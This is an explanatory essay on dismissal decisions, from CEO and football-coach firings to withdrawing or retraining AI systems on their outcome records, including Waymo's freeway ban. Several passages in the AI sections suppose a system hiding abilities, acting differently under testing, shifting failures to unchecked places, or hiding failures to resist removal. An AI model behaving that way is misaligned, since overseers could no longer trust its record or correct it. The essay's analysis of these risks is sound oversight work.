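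Any firing threshold treats some nearly identical records differently, so a jump in dismissals does not by itself prove a mistake. A public benchmark also helps outsiders see whether a board has kept its commitments. But in the models, the threshold depends on the agent's outside option and his whole record, so there is no reason for it to match one year's return on a stock index.

### Why boards fire so few chief executives

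Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, assembled data on 3,627 listed North American firms from 1994 to 2019. Boards forced out about 3% of CEOs a year. The risk was highest early in a CEO's tenure, at about 4%, and then generally declined. A quarter of the 5,005 departures were forced.

That count may be too low, because a CEO who agrees to "retire" under pressure may be recorded as leaving voluntarily. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, avoided this problem by setting aside the stated reasons for departures and estimating how many would not have happened if performance had been good. Suppose 7% of CEOs with good results leave each year, compared with 12% of all CEOs. Then 5 of every 12 departures, or 42%, are due to performance. Jenter and Lewellen's own estimates range from 38% to 55%. Their method does not show whether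 the board pushed these CEOs out or they preferred to leave a struggling firm.

They also found that boards learn about ability more slowly than standard models predict, and act as if ability changed often. A board that believed ability changed often should give recent results the most weight. But in DeMarzo and Sannikov's cash-flow contract, old shortfalls count for more than recent ones because they accumulate interest.

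Judging whether boards fire too few CEOs requires a benchmark. In The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), the finance professor Luke Taylor said that boards of Fortune 500 companies fired about 2% of CEOs a year, but that nobody had a benchmark for this figure. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, supplied one by estimating a model in which a board gradually learns how able its CEO is and can replace him at a cost. The model matches the actual firing rate only if the average board behaves as if replacing a CEO costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this cost to entrenchment, meaning any reluctance to fire the CEO that is unrelated to the firm's value. Removing the perceived cost would raise shareholder value by 3% in the model.

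Lyman used a similar model and estimated that replacing a CEO actually costs about 0.7% of the firm's assets, while boards act as if it cost 4.4%. For the median firm, those figures are about $15 million and $98 million. Boards with more independent directors acted as if the cost were about 15% lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If personal ties to the CEO explained boards' reluctance to dismiss CEOs, one might expect a larger difference, although CEOs can sometimes get sympathetic directors appointed who count as independent.

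Both studies infer entrenchment as the cost that makes the model's firing rate match the real one, so their estimates also include any good reason for keeping a CEO that the model leaves out. In Garrett and Pavan's model, for example, a board acting for shareholders may keep long-serving managers whom an efficient rule would replace. Jenter and Lewellen's results also imply that boards push out more CEOs than the official count of forced departures suggests. If so, boards are less reluctant to fire CEOs than the two studies estimate.

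### How much a few years of results reveal

Lyman's estimates also show how little a board can learn from profits. CEOs differ in ability with a standard deviation of 2.1% of assets a year, while luck has a standard deviation of 6.7%. After t years, the share of the board's initial uncertainty that remains (measured as a variance) is

1 / (1 + t × (2.1/6.7)²).

This is about two thirds after five years and 40% after fifteen. With the same numbers, a CEO who performs below average in the first year has a 40% chance of being better than the average candidate. If performance over the first five years combined is below average, the chance is still 31%. Good luck also protects weak CEOs. In model simulations, about one in four CEOs at the 90th percentile of pay is less able than the average replacement.

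Schools face a similar problem when they judge teachers by *value-added models*, which estimate a teacher's contribution from the gains in students' test scores. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* (Schochet and Chiang, 2013) derives formulas for how often such systems would misclassify teachers in the upper elementary grades. It estimates that a system comparing a teacher with the average would have an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

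These two figures are what we would expect if a teacher's luck in one year were independent of their luck in the next. Three years of data reduce the noise by a factor of √3, which lowers the error rate from 35% to 25%. If the same pattern continued and the teacher's ability never changed, it would take about 11 years of data to lower the error rate to 10%, and about 18 years to lower it to 5%.

Schochet and Chiang calculated these rates for a hypothetical rating system, not from actual dismissals. A head teacher can also visit lessons and talk to parents, which may prevent some of the errors. The share of fired teachers who were good would also depend on how many good teachers the school had hired.

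### Why results improve after a firing

Suppose a football club always has a three-eighths chance of winning a match, a one-quarter chance of drawing and a three-eighths chance of losing. With three points for a win and one for a draw, its expected total from five matches is 6.9 points. In about 12% of five-match spells, bad luck alone leaves it with three points or fewer, and it averages 2.2 points in those spells. After such a spell, its expected total from the next five matches is still 6.9 points.

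If the board replaced the coach after every such slump with an equally good one, the club's results would triple on average. This is *regression to the mean*. A very bad result tends to come from both weakness and bad luck, and the bad luck usually does not last. When clubs also differ in quality, results recover only partway, because a slump is then partly evidence of a weak team.

Comparing results before and after a firing therefore makes almost any replacement look successful. To find out whether the new coach helped, researchers need to compare the results with those that followed similar slumps when the club kept its coach.

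### Football coaches

In *In-Season Head-Coach Dismissals and the Performance of Professional Football Teams* (2014), van Ours and van Tuijl compared teams that replaced their coach during a slump with teams that kept theirs, over 14 seasons of the top Dutch league. They used bookmakers' odds to calculate how many points each team should have expected, because a team that loses its coach after a run of difficult opponents will usually face easier ones next. Teams did better after replacing their coach, but they also did better after comparable slumps in which the coach stayed. They concluded that the replacements had not improved performance.

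*Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) repeated the exercise for seven more recent Dutch seasons, in which clubs replaced 31 of 126 coaches before the season ended. It matched each firing, where possible, with another season in which the same club was equally disappointing but kept its coach. Teams gained 0.21 points per match after a firing and 0.38 after a matched slump in which the coach stayed. The difference is not statistically significant.

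The sample is small, however. The study's test statistics imply that a real benefit of 0.1 to 0.2 points per match is compatible with the data. Over half a season, that would add up to two or three points, which can decide whether a club is relegated.

A more basic weakness is that clubs do not fire coaches at random. One board may keep its coach through a slump because it has good reason to expect a recovery, such as injured players about to return. Another may fire its coach because the players have stopped listening to him. The second team might not have recovered under its old coach, in which case the comparison understates what the firing achieved.

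*For What It's Worth* (Van Ours, 2025) covers a larger sample of 264 replacements in the five biggest European leagues. The shortfall in the table is how many fewer points a team had won since the start of the season than expected from the odds.

| League | Coaches replaced | Shortfall when the coach left | Shortfall at the end of the season | Extra points per match after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
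| England | 52 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.32 |
| France | 43 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| Germany | 51 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.42 |
| Italy | 60 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| Spain | 58 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.36 |

The last column covers only coaches whose teams had not been lucky in their previous three matches. Their teams did better after the change, but the average shortfall stayed about the same. Regression to the mean would produce both results, because once a team's bad luck ends, it performs as the odds predict but does not win back the points it has lost.

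The steady shortfall is weaker evidence than it looks, because bookmakers set new odds for every match. If a new coach improved the team and the odds reflected the improvement, results would again match expectations and the shortfall would not shrink.

### Bad play and bad luck on the pitch

Football researchers can also measure how well a team played separately from the score. A team's *expected goals* are the sum of the estimated chances of scoring from each of its shots, based on details such as distance and angle. Van Ours used both teams' expected goals to calculate how many points a team deserved from each match.

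In 223 of the 264 cases, the team had taken no more points than it deserved from the three matches before the coach left. Each point of shortfall since the start of the season raised the replacement rate by between 39% (England) and 63% (Germany). Recent points also affected replacement in all five leagues, while recent expected points had a clear separate effect only in Germany. Van Ours calls this *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision or performance by a result that partly depended on chance.

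Boards can give weight to actual points without violating the informativeness principle. Expected goals are calculated as if an average player took each shot, so they may not reflect a coach's work on finishing. A coach judged only on expected goals could also raise them by telling his team to shoot more often, without improving the team. Giving recent play almost no weight is harder to justify, unless the odds already reflect it. In the Dutch data, clubs gave points and expected points about equal weight over the whole season, but over the last three matches they too reacted only to points.

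Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Does Performance Pressure Accentuate Outcome Bias?*, found that luck affects coach dismissals more as pressure to perform increases, and that bad luck accounts for most of this effect. Van Ours suggests this is because everyone blames the board if it keeps the coach and results get worse, whereas if it fires him, it has at least tried something, even if results do not improve.

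Whether a firing helps seems to depend on why results were poor. In *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, Franck and Flepp used expected goals to separate "wise" dismissals, which followed poor play, from "unwise" ones, which followed bad luck. Compared with teams that had a similar spell but kept their coach, teams improved after wise dismissals but not after unwise ones.

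One would expect this if poor play lowers the forecast for a coach but bad luck does not. It also helps explain why studies that combine all firings find little or no average benefit. Clubs may still keep a coach for reasons researchers cannot see, which could bias Franck and Flepp's comparison. Poor play can also have causes other than the coach, such as injuries, though these may also have affected clubs that kept their coach through a similar spell.

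### Investment managers

Pension funds and endowments, known as plan sponsors, hire outside firms to invest their money and can fire them. Goyal and Wahal, in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008), studied such decisions by 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire firms that had recently earned large *excess returns* (returns above a benchmark), but these firms did not keep earning them after they were hired.

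According to Steve LeCompte's summary, a 2006 draft covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings. In that draft, newly hired managers of American shares had earned excess returns of 12.0% before they were hired and 0.7% afterward.

Firms that sponsors fired usually had excess returns close to zero afterward, and sometimes positive ones. Goyal and Wahal matched some firings with the hirings that replaced them, and found that these sponsors would have earned about the same by keeping the old firm. Regression to the mean affects both firms, since the fired firm's bad luck and the new firm's good luck end at about the same time. Changing firms also costs money, so a sponsor who earns the same return either way is slightly worse off for switching.

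Underperformance was only one of the reasons for these firings, so they are an imperfect test of dismissal after poor results. A firm's returns after it was fired also don't show exactly how it would have invested if it had kept the client.

Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, studied how sponsors chose among available firms when delegating $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. Past returns and personal connections influenced the choice. The chosen firms then earned significantly less than those the sponsors passed over. Some firings may therefore fail to help because sponsors choose replacements badly, even when the firing was justified.

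### Could an unhelpful firing still serve a purpose?

The threat of dismissal may motivate people even if the firings achieve nothing. In the two-period example, the threat raised the principal's profit even though every fired agent had worked as asked. A researcher who studied only what happened after each firing would miss this gain.

Meng, in *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement*, describes another way a firm can benefit from a policy of firing even though every firing is wasteful when it happens. A CEO chooses a project and later carries it out. Only the CEO knows how good the project is, and one with a good project is tempted to call it difficult to get a larger bonus. If the board keeps CEOs who report bad projects, it must offer them a bonus large enough to make them work, and offer even more to those who report good projects. If it instead replaces CEOs who report bad projects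 and gives them severance pay, it can pay the others less. All the CEOs in the model are equally able, so the new CEO is no better than the old one.

But the same lack of improvement would appear if boards fired people only to satisfy angry supporters or shareholders, or if they were gambling on a replacement. Van Ours gives a model in which a coach's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a club earns nothing if its coach's ability is below some minimum. If the minimum is 0.6, the club should fire a coach whose ability is 0.55, even though the average newcomer's is only 0.5, because a newcomer has a 40% chance of being good enough.

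Football is also a poor setting for studying deterrence, because coaches may have little to fear from dismissal. Dutch clubs often have to pay a fired coach until his contract expires, and some fired coaches find another job in the same league that season. Executives have more to lose. Van Ours cites a 1989 study by Gilson in which executives who lost their jobs did not work for another listed firm for at least three years.

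Average points are also a limited measure of how the threat of dismissal affects effort. If the threat made every coach in a league work harder, the teams would still share roughly the same number of points. Excess returns have a similar drawback, because one investor's gain relative to the market is largely another's loss.

### How to measure deterrence

To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare people who face a stronger threat of dismissal with similar people who face a weaker one, including the many who never lose their jobs. The threat would have to differ for reasons unrelated to their ability. For example, a law might protect employees from dismissal after a fixed number of months, or an employer might introduce a stricter firing rule in some regions before others.

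Researchers could then track absences, errors or hours worked. It would be best to follow the same people before and after the change, because a stricter rule also removes weak workers and may lead others to leave, which could improve average results even if no one works harder. Researchers would also need to count mistaken terminations, because the harm from these can outweigh the gains from extra effort.

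Lyman gives an estimate of what the threat is worth for CEOs, based on a model similar to DeMarzo and Sannikov's. Let θ be the board's current estimate of the CEO's ability and θ_f the estimate at which it would fire him. Let ν be how far the estimate moves for each unit of surprise in performance, and φ what the CEO gains from diverting one unit. Rearranging Lyman's equations shows that the least the contract can promise an honest CEO, above his outside option, is

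φ(θ − θ_f)/ν.

Results must fall short by about (θ − θ_f)/ν in total before the board fires the CEO, and each unit of shortfall has to cost him at least φ, or he would divert money. Entrenchment lowers θ_f, which puts him further from dismissal, so the board has to promise him more to keep him from diverting money.

When Lyman removed entrenchment from the estimated model, average CEO pay fell by 9.1%. Entrenchment raises annual pay by about $45,000 for the least able fifth of CEOs and $907,000 for the most able fifth, who earn more performance pay.

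These figures depend on the model's assumption that CEOs would divert money if the contract allowed it. Lyman did not observe how CEOs behaved under stronger and weaker threats of dismissal. The data show that as CEOs stay longer and their risk of being fired falls, their wealth becomes more sensitive to the share price. Lyman interprets this as boards replacing the threat of dismissal with financial incentives. But CEOs may just accumulate stock options over the years, which would produce the same pattern even if the threat had never affected their behavior.

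## Correcting AI systems on their outcome records

An employer may dismiss someone partly to keep the threat of dismissal believable. The overseer of an AI system, such as a company that uses it or a regulator that licenses it, may withdraw, restrict or retrain it simply because too many of its results have been bad. How well the overseer does this depends first on how quickly a record of results can reveal a fault.

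### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 tasks without a failure, an overseer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or about 47,000 tasks if one of them fails.

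Telling two low failure rates apart also takes many tasks. Suppose an acceptable system fails once in 1,000 tasks and an unacceptable one fails twice. Over 15,700 tasks, the first averages 15.7 failures and the second 31.4. An overseer who withdraws any system with 23 or more failures makes the wrong decision about 5% of the time with either system, and no shorter trial of fixed length does as well. An overseer who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs roughly 7,000 to 9,000 tasks on average.

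Larger differences show up sooner. The next table compares a good system that fails once in 10,000 tasks with a bad one that fails once in 1,000, over a trial of 5,000 tasks.

| Failures that trigger withdrawal | Good systems withdrawn | Bad systems kept | Average failures from a bad system during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 12% | 2.8 |
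| 4 | 0.2% | 26% | 3.6 |

The last column shows the harm that comes from waiting for bad outcomes before acting. An overseer who withdraws a system after its second failure has to accept about two failures from each bad system. This may be fine for formatting errors in a report, but not for failures that could kill someone.

### Failures nobody notices

The table assumes that the overseer sees every failure. If the overseer notices only half of them, withdrawing a system after two noticed failures removes 2.6% of good systems but keeps 29% of bad ones. Withdrawing after the first noticed failure removes 22% of good systems and keeps 8% of bad ones. Both errors are more common under this stricter rule than under the two-failure rule when the overseer sees every failure, so the stricter rule does not make up for the missed failures.

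Some failures, such as a subtle error in a summary that nobody checks, do not change the outcome record. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at one, and no threshold can correct for these failures.

Partial detection can reverse the ranking of two systems. If one system fails once in 1,000 tasks and its user notices every failure, and another fails three times in 1,000 but its user notices only a fifth of them, the second system has the better record. Retraining on noticed failures carries a similar risk, because a system can improve its record by shifting its failures to places nobody checks instead of reducing them.

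### Evidence that stays valid whenever the user stops

Businesses that buy AI services face a moral hazard problem because a provider can secretly send a customer's requests to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the answers. Customers can also usually leave at any time, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this causes problems for ordinary performance contracts.

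One example uses a public leaderboard of coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at less than a third of the cost. If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the cheaper model, which reaches that success for about 64% less. If the customer instead pays only if every task succeeds, and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it again prefers the cheaper model.

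Their solution keeps a running likelihood ratio M, which starts at 1. After each task, the customer multiplies M by the probability of the result under the cheap model, divided by its probability under the promised model:

- After a success, M is multiplied by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82.
- After a failure, M is multiplied by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28.

A failure followed by two successes gives 1.28 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.86, which slightly favors the promised model. When the customer leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum B if M is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. With these multipliers, the provider gets paid if at least 55.5% of the tasks succeeded.

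Velasevic and colleagues prove that this rule has the smallest maximum payment of any contract that makes the provider prefer the promised model regardless of how the customer decides when to leave. For every possible leaving rule, they divide the extra cost of the better model by the *total variation distance* between the two models' records, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities of producing a record in the same set. B is the highest of these ratios. If the customer always leaves after one task, the distance is 0.61 − 0.50, so the ratio is the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success, like the bonus in the two-period example.

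The likelihood ratio M remains valid at any stopping time because, when the provider is honest, its average multiplier is 0.61 × 0.82 + 0.39 × 1.28 = 1, so M has no tendency to rise or fall. Even if a customer plans to leave as soon as M exceeds 20, the average value of M when the customer leaves cannot exceed 1, so M can pass 20 in at most one case in 20 (*Ville's inequality*). A customer who withholds payment only when M is above 20 will therefore wrong an honest provider at most 5% of the time, whenever the customer chooses to leave. By contrast, a customer who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every task will almost certainly reject an honest provider eventually.

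This protection slows detection when the evidence is weak. With a cutoff of 20, a provider that always uses the cheap model takes about 120 tasks on average to cross it. The cutoff also fails to deter cheating if the customer may leave after a single task, because one failure raises M only to 1.28 and the provider still gets paid. To deter cheating in that case, the customer must be able to withhold payment after one failure, even though an honest provider fails 39% of the time.

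The parties can avoid this by agreeing that the customer may leave only after a batch of tasks. After 200 tasks, M is above 20 for about 74% of cheating providers and 0.6% of honest ones.

When the customer doesn't know either model's success rate, Velasevic and colleagues replace M with a bet against the provider's promised average quality, s₀. The customer chooses a stake λ before each task and, after a result of quality s, multiplies the running total by 1 + λ(s₀ − s). The total therefore rises when quality is below the promised level and falls when it is above. Ville's inequality still applies as long as the provider keeps its promise. With s₀ = 0.61 and λ = 0.46, the bet reproduces the multipliers of 0.82 and 1.28.

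The contract assumes the customer has enough bargaining power to set such terms. It may also fail to deter a model the customer did not have in mind, even one that is worse and more expensive than the model it was designed to deter. On the leaderboard data, though, a contract designed to deter one older Claude model also deterred all the other Claude models listed.

The provider is the party with incentives, because it chooses the model, bears its cost and wants the payment. The contract works even if the model that answers the questions wants nothing.

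The same is true of *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, in which Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the customer run a cheap check first and pay for a thorough inspection only when the first result justifies it. The cost of inspection can cancel out the customer's entire gain. For example, if good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, but the customer can recognize it only through an inspection that costs 1, the customer gains nothing.

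The customer could instead inspect one job in 1,000 and pay 1,000 for good work when inspecting, which would cut the average inspection cost to 0.001. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, much as Holmström considered Mirrlees's extreme penalties unrealistic. They rule it out by capping the payment after an inspection or by assuming that the customer cannot commit to how often it will inspect.

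### Does the AI system care about losing access?

Some recent work does treat the AI system itself as the agent. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models a personal assistant that keeps its memory and identity over many tasks. It chooses how much effort to make, and its owner can end the relationship after a failure. Su derives how much weight the assistant must put on the future for this threat to motivate it. With high effort it succeeds with probability p_H and with low effort p_L. Let Δp be the difference, Δc the extra cost of high effort, c_L the cost of low effort, w the bonus for success and s the probability that the owner verifies the result. The assistant makes the effort if its discount factor is at least

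(Δc − wsΔp) / (wsp_L − c_L),

or at any discount factor if this is negative.

The required discount factor is 0.2 with the numbers from the two-period example and with full verification and a bonus of 2.5. But this formula assumes that a shirking assistant always loses the relationship and a working one never does. If the owner ends the relationship after any failure, a working assistant also loses it 20% of the time, which makes the future worth less and raises the required discount factor to 0.5.

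Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models on 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings. In half of the trials, Su told the model in the prompt that its bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. Among trials with a fixed model and budget, the success rate was 86.7% with this message and 90.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sending valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a retry raised success to 100%.

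The trials are only weak evidence that language models do not care about continuation. Nothing happened to a model that failed, and three of the four types of task were so easy that the models always succeeded, which left only 15 scheduling tasks that could reveal a response. Su's simulation also provides little evidence on this question, because Su assumed the value of continuation. Removing the rewards for long service from the simulation changed the return on resources by just 0.1%, because the bonuses were already large enough to motivate effort.

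In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) assumes more broadly that an AI agent may have private objectives and hidden abilities, and that it considers how its conduct now will affect what it will be allowed to do later. Future access to tools, computing power or deployment then works like promised value. The overseer can extend this access after good evidence and cut it after bad evidence. Tian also builds on Bergemann, Koh and Morris's point that a system can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. A system that does poorly on a test may therefore have an ability that it will use later.

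If an AI system does value staying in operation, the threat of withdrawal can backfire. Su warns that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to protect its continued operation. The models of dismissal in earlier sections mostly leave out this possibility. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, the manager can underreport cash but cannot stop the principal from firing him. An AI system with access to its own logs might hide failures or interfere with its removal, and the threat would give it a reason to do so.

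### Waymo's crash record and California's freeway bar

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has an unusually large outcome record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

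The record provides less evidence about rarer outcomes. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few events, chance could explain a count of 3 even if the long-run average over this distance were nearly 9. That average would still be 85% below the human figure. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers.

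The comparison also depends on where and how the cars drive. It covers only city streets and combines many versions of the software. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin.

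No regulator could demand evidence on this scale before allowing a system on the road. California requires 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for ordinary driverless cars, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Driving that far without an injury crash can only show that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, 16 times the human rate. Showing a rate below the human one would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The required miles can expose obvious faults, but a regulator needs other evidence to conclude that a car is safe.

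On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three cars had just entered a closed section of Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's (2026) *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

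The bar is consistent with the crash record. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because it has too few miles on them, so 271 million miles on city streets are little evidence of how a car handles a closed freeway lane.

The DMV also acted on conduct, which can reveal a fault long before anyone gets hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that one construction-zone entry in 200 injures somebody. After 15 entries, a regulator who counted only injuries would have a 93% chance of seeing a clean record, even though the cars had made the same dangerous mistake every time.

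Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. According to FOX Business, it recalled the software in June after more than a dozen such incidents. A letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2026), confirms that the recall covered 3,871 vehicles. A recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), says the software update began on June 16.

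The new incidents in November were therefore also evidence about the fix. If a regulator had been 80% confident that the fix worked, and had put the chance of such a recurrence at 1% with a working fix and 50% with a faulty one, its confidence should have fallen to about 7%.

Acting on conduct can also lead to mistakes, because some conduct looks dangerous but rarely causes harm. The DMV's statement did not include a comparison with how often human drivers enter closed lanes. If Waymo's cars are otherwise much safer than human drivers on freeways, moving those trips to ordinary cars could cause more injuries than it prevents, but there is not enough public freeway data to tell.

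The ban at least limited the harm from a possible mistake, since it applied only to the roads where the fault had appeared. It will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The loss of business gives the company a reason to find a better fix, whether or not its software can anticipate anything.

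### One system with thousands of copies

An employer learns about a manager from one career, while an AI developer can combine the records of every copy of a system. If a system handles a million tasks a day, it completes 30,000 in about 43 minutes, so an overseer can quickly measure even a very low failure rate. Delays in noticing and responding to failures then matter more than sample size. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a three-day delay allows 3,000 failures.

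Correction can be just as fast. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025), on cars that moved off while a school bus was still stopping traffic, states that all the affected vehicles had already received new software. The overseer can also lose little by replacing a faulty version if an older one still works, so it does not need a reputation for strictness to make withdrawal believable.

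But copies of an AI system share its faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road on April 20, 2026. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Taking only that car off the road would have achieved almost nothing, because the others would have reacted in the same way. A human taxi driver's mistake would be much weaker evidence about the company's other drivers.

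Shared faults also make the sample sizes above too small, because those assume independent tasks. Suppose 30,000 tasks consist of only 300 different situations, and every copy responds to a given situation in the same way. The overseer then has only 300 independent observations and, if none is a failure, can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000. The three cars that entered the Route 101 closure may amount to little more than one observation for the same reason.

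Updates also limit how much evidence each version can accumulate. A developer who releases a new version after every 5,000 tasks can never use one version's clean record to rule out a failure rate below 6 in 10,000. Old results help only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, and updates are meant to change behavior. Waymo pools data from its versions partly because splitting the data would make its comparisons less precise. The pooled figure measures the cars' past performance well but is a weaker guide to the version now on the road.

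A system may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose it suspects this in 95% of 30,000 trials, behaves perfectly in those, and happens not to fail in the rest. Only the remaining 1,500 trials provide evidence about ordinary use, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500. The overseer may not know which 1,500 they are. Records from real use avoid this problem, but collecting them exposes real people to the failures.

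### Which results carry over to AI

Some of the findings about dismissal depend only on probability, so they apply to people, software and machines. Others apply only to an agent that anticipates the dismissal rule and would lose something if the relationship ended.

| Result | Does it need an agent that values continuation? |
|---|---|
| No failures in n independent tasks bounds the failure rate at about 3/n | No |
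| A stricter threshold removes more bad systems and more good ones | No |
| The share of good systems among those withdrawn depends on how many were good to begin with | No |
| Results tend to improve after a bad spell, even without a better replacement | No |
| A likelihood-ratio cutoff limits mistaken withdrawals whenever the overseer stops | No |
| The threat of withdrawal increases effort or honesty | Yes |
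| Future access can replace part of today's reward | Yes |
| A suspension punishes by delaying future rewards | Yes |
| The overseer should withdraw a system that it still expects to perform well | Yes, if the purpose is to keep a threat believable |

The last row matters most for an overseer's policy. Firing a good agent had deterrent value in the two-period example, but withdrawing a good version of an AI system after a run of bad luck has none if the system does not respond to threats. In that case, the overseer can pause the version, investigate the failures and put it back into service without weakening anyone's incentives.

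The company behind the system may still respond to the threat of termination. A regulator who always forgives failures that turn out to be bad luck gives a developer less reason to prevent them, just as Crémer's better-informed principal finds it harder to motivate an agent. A regulator could therefore sensibly return the software to service and still fine the company, which can usually afford to pay, unlike most agents in these models.
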